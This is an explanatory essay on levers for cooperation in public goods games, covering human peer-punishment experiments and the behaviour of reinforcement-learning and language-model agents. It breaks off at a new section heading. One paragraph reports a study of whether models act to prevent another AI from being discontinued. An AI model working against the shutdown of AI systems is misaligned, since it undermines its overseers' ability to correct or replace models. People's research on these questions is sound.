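# Which Institutions Make Artificial Agents Cooperate

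## The public goods game and the three kinds of player

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by leaving the work to others, but everyone loses if they all do so. Examples include overfishing and a software library that many firms use but nobody maintains. Economists study social dilemmas with the public goods game, an experiment in which players decide how much of their money to put in a common pot. Left to themselves, groups of people usually give less and less as the game goes on. This pattern often changes once the players can fine each other, talk, or look up one another's records. Each of these is a lever, a change that somebody makes to a game's rules or information to raise cooperation.

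Most of the classic evidence on levers comes from experiments on people, but programs now face the same dilemmas. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, points to shopping assistants that already make purchases and marketplaces where AI agents bargain on both sides. These are language-model agents, which read the rules and history of a game as text and respond with an action. Reinforcement-learning agents, an older kind, learn by trial and error from numerical reward. A lever that works on people may not work on either kind of agent, because it has to act on each through a different mechanism.

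### The game

Each of N players starts a round with E tokens and puts some number of them, c, in the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits the result equally among all N players, including those who gave nothing. Player i earns

π_i = E − c_i + m × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N), where m = r/N.

The number m is the marginal per capita return, the amount each player gets back for every token anyone contributes. The game is a dilemma when r is above 1 and m is below 1, because each token contributed then returns more than one token to the group as a whole but less than one to the player who gave it.

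Take four players with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, so that r is 1.6. The economists Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran this version on people in 2008, over ten rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, and Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave the same game to language models, which makes it a convenient yardstick. If every player gives either everything or nothing, the earnings are these:

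| Players who give all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A contributor who switches to free riding, which means sharing the pot while giving little or nothing, keeps 20 tokens and loses 8 from the pot. The net gain is 12 tokens whatever the other three players do, so a player who cares only about tokens will keep all 20. If all four do this, each ends up with 20 tokens, whereas full cooperation would have given each of them 32. This outcome is the only equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

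*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) uses normalised efficiency to compare games with different stakes. This measure puts group earnings on a scale where 0 is everyone free riding and 1 is everyone contributing fully. In the example, the group earns 80 tokens if everyone free rides and 128 if everyone contributes fully, so a group that earns 104 scores 0.5.

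### When repetition is enough

Suppose the same four people play repeatedly, with a chance δ of another round after each one. Each person contributes everything, but stops contributing for good if anyone holds back.

A player who is thinking of defecting now has something to lose. Defection brings 12 extra tokens this round (44 in place of 32). From the next round on the group is dead, and the defector earns 20 where 32 was on offer, a loss of 12 in every round still to come. The expected number of such rounds is δ/(1−δ). Defection does not pay if 12 × δ/(1−δ) is at least 12, which means δ of at least 0.5. The general version runs the same way. Per token, defection gains 1−m once and costs mN−1 in each later round, and solving for δ gives

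δ ≥ (1−m) / (m(N−1)).

So a 50% chance of meeting again is enough, in principle, for four selfish players to sustain full cooperation without fines, promises or any record beyond what they saw each other do.

This result holds only in principle, because it depends on several assumptions. One is that the players don't know which round is the last. If they know the game ends after round ten, nobody has a reason to contribute in that round. Nothing done in round nine can change that, so nobody has a reason to contribute in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, therefore uses a biased coin to decide whether the game continues.

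Universal free riding also remains an equilibrium, however large δ is. If the other three players never give, a player who gives 20 tokens gets back only 8. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. A group that starts out suspicious can stay suspicious, even though each member is acting sensibly.

The threat is also blunt, because the only way to hurt a free rider is to stop contributing, which hurts the other contributors just as much. With ten players and a return of 0.5, the formula gives a minimum δ of only 0.11, because a defector loses the contributions of nine people. But the formula assumes that nobody ever makes a mistake, and ten players have more chances than four to misread an instruction or miss a payment and so end cooperation for everyone. Other levers are interesting largely because they can aim the loss at the player who caused it, or get a group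 to expect cooperation in the first place.

### Three routes

People have preferences that the payoff formula leaves out. Many are conditional cooperators, who give if they think others will. An intervention can change how much they give by changing what they expect of others, without changing the payoffs. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026), participants could not use AI themselves, but some learned that others in their group might consult it. Those participants gave less. They also reported expecting smaller contributions from others and considering smaller contributions appropriate, while the share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same.

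A reinforcement-learning agent takes no account of what is appropriate unless its designer builds that into the reward. In the four-player game, each token it contributes lowers its reward by 0.6 whatever the others do, so trial and error pushes its contributions towards zero. Announcing a rule to such an agent has no effect, and a fine changes its behaviour only if it alters the reward that follows an action and the agent has been fined often enough in training to learn the connection.

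Language-model agents receive the game as a written prompt. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, for ten agents with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.5. The prompt gives the payoff rule and forbids communication. It also includes a statement that the group earns more when contributions are high and a request to consider how the agent's choice "shapes what follows". These two additions could plausibly change the agent's answer, even though they don't change the payoffs. The agent replies with a number and a reason of at most twelve words.

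Wording of this kind has measurable effects. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) found that asking models for their expectations raised the average contribution by 0.98 at a return of 0.4, by 1.06 at 0.5 and by 1.22 at 0.8. These three effects were statistically indistinguishable, so the question worked about equally well at low and high returns, even though it didn't change anyone's earnings. Bin Tareaf tested wording in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player relative of the public goods game, and found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate (Qwen3-14B) by 58 percentage points.

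Habits left by training affect a model's behaviour, as well as the text. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separated habit from calculation with a variant of the game. Six players hold 40 units each and contribute over ten rounds towards a target of 120. If they miss it, a catastrophe wipes out their savings with probability p. At p = 0 there is no risk of catastrophe, so a contribution only reduces a player's savings. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave about 20 units each, the equal share of the target. Qwen3-235B gave 18 and Grok 4.20 gave 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, but it gave its usual 20 at every risk above zero.

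Claude and Gemini cut their contributions at p = 0 to almost nothing when told in one sentence that only their own cash mattered, but Grok kept contributing. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when Huynh and colleagues asked them separately which choice paid better at a given risk. Their contributions hardly changed with the risk, even though their answers did. Strong risk aversion might explain why contributions stayed flat when p was above zero, but it cannot explain why the models contributed at p = 0.

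This matters for any intervention that works through incentives. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested whether models act to prevent another AI from being discontinued, and varied whether their choices were public. Publicity made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1 or GLM 5.3. If an agent already behaves well without an audience, adding one may not improve its behavior.

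### Play without any lever

People playing the standard game contribute less over time. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark figures for humans, contributions fall from 50% of their tokens in the first round to 15% in the tenth. In the four-player example, each player's contribution would fall from 10 tokens to 3, and their earnings from 26 to 21.8. Conditional cooperation is enough to produce this decline. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that cooperates conditionally, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%. Later experiments showed that peer punishment can halt the decline in people.

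The decline is typical of groups that cannot talk or sanction, but it is not inevitable. Alsobay and colleagues sampled 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, and contributions averaged 73% in their first set of games without punishment. But some of those versions had other ways to encourage cooperation, such as a chat window or the power to reward, and in some the tokens started in the pot and players had to withdraw them.

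Learning programs also drift toward defection, but for a different reason. Tewolde and colleagues draw on three decades of work in which agents that learn independently tend to converge on defection in one-shot dilemmas. The drift can be slow. Over Bin Tareaf's ten rounds, a basic reinforcement learner reduced its contributions by only 3 points out of 100. Some learners cooperate in some games. Affonso cites pricing programs that learned to keep prices high together.

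Language models show no typical trajectory. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran a one-shot game in which four players each give or keep 100 points and the pot doubles. GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, gave in 20. In the same comparison, giving fell from 100 trials to 2 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 23 to 0 for DeepSeek's models, but only from 99 to 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o itself reason in fifteen steps, its rate of giving fell from 96% to 33%.

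Keeping the points pays more in a single round, so o1's choice there can be defended as correct. It is harder to defend in the repeated version, where the models played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. The return was 0.5, at which the condition above requires only a one-in-three chance of another round. Groups made up entirely of o1 still cooperated only about 20% of the time, and they earned less than a fifth of what all-GPT-4o groups did. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than its partners but lowered the group's cooperation from 57.5% to below half.

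More capable models do not always give less, as Affonso's survey of 25 models across 38 games shows. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over roughly the same period. The extremes call for some caution. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 48.4%, so part of OpenAI's fall reflects size. The frontier models also played only scripted opponents, once per game, whereas the smaller models played each other too. It still seems impossible to predict from capability whether cooperation will rise or fall within a company's range.

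Models also differ in how they play near the end of a game. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with the 10 to 20% that Affonso gives for people.

In the four-player game, most open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) resemble people only in the first round. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven opened within 10 percentage points of the human 50%. Of the eleven, seven then gave more as the game went on, three stayed level and one gave less. Teo found flat or rising contributions at every size of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from half a billion parameters to 32 billion. Those models gave more when the prompt described an indefinite horizon than a finite one, which is consistent with the repetition argument. But they did not cut back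 in a round that the prompt marked as final. They seem to have learned to associate long horizons with cooperation without learning the reasoning behind it.

Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas with no mechanism to encourage cooperation. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because their agents played to maximise their own payoff, and Huynh and colleagues found that stating such a goal removes much of the habitual giving.

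There is still little evidence on models from the second half of 2026. The most direct comes from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and five open models in two small simulated worlds. In the first, apples grow only while somebody cleans a shared river, and cleaning earns nothing. In the second, apples regrow only if the players leave some on the trees. The agents could not communicate and had to work out hidden rules as they played. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both worlds. In the first world, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over time. In the second, every team eventually stripped the trees bare, although the strongest model discussed the dilemma in its notes. Each result rests on three sampled worlds per model, and the hidden rules make it hard to tell whether the agents were selfish or confused.

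In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested agents that lose nothing by sharing information and are told to maximize group revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result. When the experimenters' software answered every request on its behalf, o3 reached 95%, so it understood the task well enough but failed to send information to others.

### Five tests of a reliable lever

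With players this various, a rise in contributions in one experiment is weak evidence for a lever. A reliable lever should pass five tests.

A method for getting agents to cooperate should work across models. The spread in Affonso's data suggests that a method that succeeds with one company's model may fail with another's, or with next year's version of the same one. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents learned how similar their partners were to them. In the public goods game, the hardest dilemma tested, Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%, while Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

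Cooperation should work in mixed groups, since nobody can count on meeting copies of their own agent. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which tends to stop contributing in the last round, replaced one of them, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. But in Guo and colleagues' river world, a single cooperative agent kept the river clean for a mixed team, though this reduced its own earnings.

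An institution should keep agents cooperating even under pressure to maximise payoff. Owners will copy the agents that earn most, and within any group the lowest contributor earns most. Tewolde and colleagues model this pressure with replicator dynamics, in which agent types that earn more become more common. Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation of high earners and found that the outcome depended on which agents competed with each other. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, and at a 90% risk of catastrophe groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, imitation favoured the fair-sharing Gemini at moderate and high risk.

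An institution should work even against an adversary, a player who looks for gaps in the rules. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in round ten, when no one can retaliate, is a mild example. Some adversaries may not want tokens, and an institution that only makes free riding unprofitable won't stop an agent that withholds help for no gain, as o3 did.

A lever should also leave the group better off after its own costs. Suppose fines raise contributions in the four-player game from 10 tokens each to 15. The pot's multiplier turns those 20 extra tokens into a net gain of 12 for the group. If each token spent on a fine takes three from its target, a common rate in experiments, the group loses four tokens for each one spent. Spending three tokens per round on fines would use up the entire gain, but the lever would still look successful if we measured only contributions.

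## Peer punishment in human groups

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round of the public goods game. Players contribute, see what everyone gave, and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In a common version, each token a player spends on punishment takes three tokens from the target.

### The arithmetic of a fine

In the four-player game, a lone free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than full cooperation would have paid. Four punishment points take away those 12 tokens, which makes the free rider indifferent. A fifth point brings the free rider down to 29, so that free riding loses money. In general, if each point takes f tokens, the number of points that cancels the gain is

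(1 − m) × tokens withheld / f.

At a fine of three tokens per point, that comes to one point for every five tokens withheld, or four points for a free rider who withholds 20. The same free rider would need twelve points if the fine were one token per point.

Suppose one contributor buys all five points and ends the round with 19 tokens, while the other two contributors keep their 24. If the free rider then gives 20 tokens in the next round, the pot pays every player 8 tokens more than it would have. The punisher recovers the 5 tokens spent and 3 more in a single round, but the two contributors who spent nothing also gain 8. Each of the three therefore wants the free rider fined but would rather someone else bought the points. Contributing to the pot but leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding.

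The punisher's profit also depends on playing another round with the same people. In a known last round, a player who cares only about tokens has no reason to punish, so the threat of a fine is not credible. Cooperation then unravels from the last round backwards, just as it does without fines.

Players could fine the people who fail to punish, but imposing those fines also costs money, which someone can avoid paying. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* describes a game in which people who contributed without punishing could be fined the same amount as defectors. When the players themselves had to pay for the fines, this rule usually made them pay more, because there were more people to punish.

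### What people did instead

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a four-player game in which selfish players should never punish. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew when each set would end. Some kept the same three partners for all ten rounds, while others joined a new random group every round. The screen listed the other players' contributions in a random order, so nobody could build a reputation, and nobody learned who had fined them.

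The fine worked a little differently from the one above. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings, and the price per point rose with the number a player gave to one person: one point cost 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. Punishing someone therefore cost less in total when several players split the points. If three contributors each bought one point against a lone free rider with 44 tokens, that player would be left with 30.8, just less than they would have earned by contributing.

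Punishment raised average contributions from 7.5 tokens to 17.0 in the fixed groups and from 3.7 to 11.5 in the reshuffled groups. It made the most difference at the end, when in theory it is least likely to work. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it.

Contributions also jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it. Fehr and Gächter point out that this is hard to explain with a model in which selfish players learn only from past rewards, because the players changed their behaviour before they had learned from any new fines. They seem to have expected other people to punish.

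Players were right to expect punishment. In fixed groups, a player who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, while players who gave more than the average received few. Players who were fined in these groups raised their next contribution in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. In the reshuffled groups, they did so in 78% of cases, by 3.8 tokens.

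Hope of future profit can't fully explain why people paid to punish. Fehr and Gächter ran extra sessions in which no two people met twice, and the players still punished, even in the final round. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 people who had not played how they would feel on meeting someone who gave 2 when the others gave about 16. The median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance. It fell to 4 when the others had given only about 5. People who imagined themselves as the free rider expected even more anger from the others, with a median of 7. Because the situations were imagined, these answers support the explanation but don't prove it. They also fit the jump in contributions, since a free rider who expects anger has a reason to take the threat of punishment seriously.

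In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. The fixed groups were ahead by round four, but the reshuffled groups took until round nine.

### When contributors get the fines

Fehr and Gächter ran another punishment experiment in 2002, and other researchers went on to use its design widely. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) adapted it for 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using the four-player game and three-token fine from the example. The groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class, which makes it harder to attribute the differences between cities to who took part.

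Those differences were large. The table lists eight of the cities, from least to most antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
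| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. Students punished free riders in every city, and the severity varied only modestly between cities. The cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. In some cities, students fined these people about as harshly as they fined free riders. Average contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities.

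Under the payoff rule, the extra 8.7 tokens that each player contributed in Boston raised earnings before punishment by about 5.2 tokens per player per round, enough to offset the loss from 1.3 punishment points each. In Athens and Riyadh, contributions did not rise, so each punishment point reduced the group's earnings by four tokens with no gain to offset it.

Revenge explains at least some of the antisocial punishment. The more punishment points people had received in one round, the more they spent on punishing contributors in the next. They didn't know who had fined them, so they may have blamed the people who gave most. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players resented generous people for making them look bad, or wanted to finish ahead of the others. Punishment serves that last aim because each point costs the punisher one token and the target three, which improves the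 punisher's relative position by two tokens, whatever the target has done.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside good formal institutions, not as a substitute for them. That is plausible, but it rests on correlations among 16 groups of students. Fines also can't be the only reason contributions were low in the cities that punished contributors most, because students there were already giving less in the first round, before anyone had been fined.

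### When the target can strike back

In both of these experiments, punishers were anonymous and the round ended once they had acted. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let the targets punish back. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish. An early draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reports that average contributions fell steadily in both fixed and reshuffled groups, about as fast as without punishment.

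In the example, a little retaliation is enough to make punishment unprofitable. A contributor who buys five punishment points spends 5 tokens and gains 8 if the free rider then contributes everything for one round. If the free rider buys just two points in return, the contributor loses 6 tokens and ends up 3 down overall, while the free rider spends only 2. A free rider known to retaliate might not have to do it often, because each contributor can leave the punishing to someone else.

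### Whether the cost comes back

Even a fine aimed at a free rider takes time to pay off. A five-point fine costs the group 20 tokens, counting what the punisher spends and what the target loses. Turning one free rider into a full contributor earns the group 12 more tokens per round, so the group needs two rounds of full contributions from that player to recover the 20 tokens. If players have to keep fining people, the group may never recover the cost.

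Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested a much longer game of 50 rounds in 2008. Bryner reported in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that players with punishment earned far more than players without it. They contributed more and needed fewer fines as the game went on. Gächter said that "punishment just works as a threat". According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some players still tried to free-ride in the closing stage, or punished others because nobody could respond any more.

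The long game still protected punishers in a way that ordinary life often doesn't. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise group earnings, even in the long run, once players can choose from more punishment strategies. Additional rounds give people more time to retaliate as well as to recover the cost of early fines.

### How much punishment helps on average

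Individually, these experiments can support almost any view of punishment. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 effects from 76 papers, including 37 unpublished effects. The average effect was 0.70 standard deviations for punishment and 0.51 for reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. If contributions follow a bell curve, the average person who faces punishment contributes more than about 76% of people who don't. The figure for reward is about 70%.

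Punishment worked better in groups that stayed together than in groups that changed every round. Both punishment and reward worked better when people had to pay to use them. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that paying to punish shows that you care about the group. If so, the cost of punishing is part of what makes punishment work, even though it also gives people a reason to leave punishing to others.

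These are effects on cooperation, and Balliet and colleagues say they did not measure whether the incentives were worth their cost. A group could therefore show an effect of 0.70 and still end up poorer.

The experiment by Alsobay and colleagues measured both across a much wider range of games than any earlier experiment. MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), which announced the experiment's publication in *Science*, reports that by then there were more than 2,500 papers on punishment in public goods games. Most experiments in this field vary one or a few features and hold the rest fixed, which makes it hard to tell which features matter most or how they combine.

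Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once. Groups had from 2 to 20 players, games lasted from 1 to 30 rounds, and the return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. Some groups could chat, some could reward each other, and some could see what everyone had earned. Other features included whether players knew when the game would end, whether they learned who had punished them, how much a fine cost the punisher, and how much it took from the player punished. The last feature was punishment itself. Each combination of the other 13 had two versions, one that allowed punishment and one that didn't.

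The first wave covered 320 conditions, most with a single game each, to map as many kinds of game as possible. The second covered 40 new conditions, with 8 to 12 games each, to check the patterns found in the first.

Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. Normalised efficiency, the 0-to-1 scale of group earnings, went the other way on average, but with a very wide spread:

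| | Efficiency without punishment | Efficiency with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, average | 0.71 | 0.63 | −11% |
| First wave, largest gain | 0.56 | 0.80 | +43% |
| First wave, largest loss | 0.78 | 0.44 | −44% |
| Second wave, average | 0.72 | 0.68 | −5.5% |
| Second wave, largest gain | 0.63 | 0.81 | +29% |
| Second wave, largest loss | 0.72 | 0.40 | −44% |

Without fines or rewards, normalised efficiency equals the share of the endowment that people contribute. Contributions of 80% should therefore have given an efficiency of about 0.80. The first-wave groups reached 0.63, so the fines used up roughly 0.17 for an increase of 0.07.

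The average loss in the second wave was smaller, and its confidence interval just included zero. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only 34% to 37% of the variation in their estimates comes from real differences between settings, and the rest is sampling noise. The largest gain and the largest loss among 20 such noisy estimates will usually overstate the true range. Each first-wave extreme is also an average over a cluster of similar games, not a result for any one design. Still, noise is unlikely to explain the whole spread, because a statistical model could predict some of it in advance.

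### Which settings make punishment pay

Alsobay and colleagues fitted the model, a regression on each feature and every pair of features, to the first wave. For each new game in the second wave, the model used the game's features and how well groups did without punishment to predict how well groups would do with it. The model accounted for 53% of the variation, compared with 2% for the average forecast of 53 academics and 5% for that of 500 laypeople. None of the 553 individual forecasters beat the model.

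To see which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time across the second-wave games and measured how much the prediction error rose. Shuffling whether players could chat raised the error by 60%. The next most important feature was whether tokens started in the players' own accounts or in the pot (18%), followed by whether players could give any amount or had to give all or nothing, and then the length of the game (11.5%). Shuffling the option to reward others raised the error by 4.6%.

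Chat also had the most consistent effect: it always raised the predicted result. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that a group that can talk can agree on what each member should give and what will happen to those who don't. It can also divide up the punishing, so that one free rider isn't fined three times while another isn't fined at all. Talk could help with the problem of who pays to punish, although their experiment doesn't show which of these things the groups did.

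Chat may also rank high partly because it helps groups even when they can't punish. The model predicted the level of efficiency with punishment, not the change that punishment caused. It took account of how groups performed without punishment, but in the first wave that figure generally came from a single noisy game, so it may not have fully separated out chat's general benefit.

Other features helped or hurt depending on the rest of the game's design. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat, and less so if they could see each other's earnings. Time alone may therefore not be enough, which qualifies the lesson of the 50-round game. Visible earnings might do harm because players see that those who never punish end up richer, or because they can more easily work out whom to retaliate against. Starting the tokens in the pot made punishment more effective when players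 could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to take everything or nothing.

The strength of the fine hardly mattered, since shuffling the ratio of tokens taken to tokens spent barely affected the model's predictions. This is surprising, because a fine that takes four tokens per token spent should deter free riders far more cheaply than one that takes a single token. One possible reason is that a stronger fine also does more damage when people aim it badly or use it in revenge. Alsobay and colleagues also say that their model may have fitted quirks of the first wave on this point.

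All participants came from two online platforms, so the experiment provides little evidence about the differences between populations that Herrmann and colleagues found. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the experiment's leaders, also warned in MIT Sloan's announcement against applying the results directly to policies on matters such as vaccination or recycling.

### What punishment needs from the punishers

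Punishment must first target the right people, because a player deciding whether to contribute compares the fines for free riding with the fines for contributing. In the four-player game, free riders must receive over four points more than contributors, so if contributors receive two points each on average, free riders must receive more than six. If everybody receives the same number, punishment makes contributing no more attractive, however many points people buy. In Herrmann and colleagues' data, an extra point of punishment for free riders went with about half a token more in average contributions, while an extra point for contributors went with a drop of 1.3 to 2.2 tokens.

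Players must also be willing to pay to punish when others won't, including in the last round, when they can get nothing back. People often are, apparently because free riding makes them angry. Players who don't get angry would need some other reason to punish, because the payoffs alone don't provide one.

The third requirement is restraint. Suppose each of the three contributors, unsure whether the others will act, buys five punishment points against the same free rider. The group loses 60 tokens to punish someone who gained 12 by free riding. Even if the free rider contributes everything from then on, the group needs five rounds to recover the loss, compared with two if the contributors had bought five points in total.

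## Peer punishment among artificial agents

A reinforcement-learning agent will punish free riders only if punishing raises its own reward, because it doesn't get angry at them. In the four-player game, fining a free rider costs the punisher 5 tokens immediately, while the gain of 8 tokens a round comes later and goes equally to contributors who didn't pay for the fine.

### Why trial and error discourages punishment

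People in Fehr and Gächter's experiments gave more as soon as they heard about fines, but a learning program changes its behaviour only after being fined many times. If a free rider needs 20 fines to learn, a lone punisher would spend 100 tokens before gaining anything. At a gain of 8 tokens a round, the punisher would then need 13 rounds to recover them.

The problem is worse because the punisher is learning too. After imposing a few fines, it has only had losses, so it tends to stop punishing long before the free rider has learned anything. Even if the free rider does change, the punisher's extra tokens arrive later, mixed in with the effects of everyone else's changing behaviour. This makes it unusually hard to work out which past action produced a reward, which is called the credit-assignment problem.

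### Paying agents to enforce rules

One way around this is to let punishers gain more than they lose. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021; published in *PNAS* in 2022) did this in a small simulated world. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid eating berries of 24 colours. Each berry earned 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and starting 100 steps after eating it, an agent earned only 1 point per berry. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

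In some populations, the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. They marked any agent that ate one by changing its colour in the other agents' view, and they rewarded agents for punishing it. An agent that hit a marked agent with the beam lost 20 points but gained the 35 its target lost, for a net gain of 15. Hitting an unmarked agent still lost the punisher 20 points, with no reward to offset it.

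Agents without a taboo stopped punishing fastest, as the argument above predicts, and never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Agents with the taboo first became good at hitting marked targets. They started to avoid the berry only after that, because eating it now led to a quick and fairly certain loss.

A third set of populations had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, and these agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry faster and more completely. The announcement of *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) attributes this to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry the agent ate, so enforcing the taboo on the harmless berry trains agents to enforce the one on the poisonous berry. The variation between populations fits this account. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those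 that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was weaker, at −0.50, and just missed statistical significance.

Even correct punishment reduced the group's total earnings. The bounty only moved points from the target to the punisher, so each hit on a marked agent still lost the group 20 points, about as much as an agent loses to poisoning over seven berries. A hit on an unmarked agent lost the group 55. The harmless taboo therefore raised total earnings only in the middle of training. An earlier draft, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that some populations with just the useful taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, while those with both taboos did not.

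Berries were plentiful in this world, and an agent that avoided poison benefited itself. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for enforcing it, but not that they will give up reward to protect a shared resource. The bounty also depends on a reliable mark. If an agent could get an innocent rival marked, it could collect 15 points for punishing good behaviour.

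### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to work out for themselves what deserved punishment. They played two games with a free-rider problem. In the first, agents planted and ate berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, but all of them preferred eating to planting. In the second, apples grew only if agents cleaned up pollution and concentrated on one of its two types. Agents took on the colour of their latest work and turned grey after eating, which made free riders easy to spot.

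The agents could also zap each other. One zap froze the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps.

Each agent trained a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. It learned from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, and of whether it did. The agent then received a reward of

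- +α for zapping when the classifier predicted punishment
- −β for zapping when it did not
- 0 for not zapping.

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent lost more by punishing differently from the group than it gained by punishing as the group did.

Groups of these agents earned more than groups of ordinary learners in both games, even after subtracting losses from zaps and excluding the artificial bonus. They still zapped about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game. Ordinary learners zapped partly to drive competitors away from food. The bonus changed whom agents zapped, and successful human groups also differed from unsuccessful ones in whom they zapped.

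Chance partly determined which behaviour the group learned to punish. If agents planted blue berries early and zapped those who didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern and the bonus strengthened it. Some groups settled on blue, a colour no agent preferred. An owner with many agents could perhaps exploit this by having them punish a chosen behaviour early in training, though Vinitsky and colleagues did not test that.

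The researchers had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, because when learning continued, earnings rose sharply and then fell back. They suggest that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifiers no longer receive examples of misbehaviour and lose the ability to recognise it. Agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed, without the public record, still outperformed ordinary learners, but by less.

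The bonus motivates agents to punish, as anger seems to do in people, but a developer has to add it. A developer who left it out would have an agent that spends no time punishing and still benefits when others punish. Second-order free riding would then return as a problem among developers, and a test in which every agent has the bonus can't detect it.

### From learned rewards to language models

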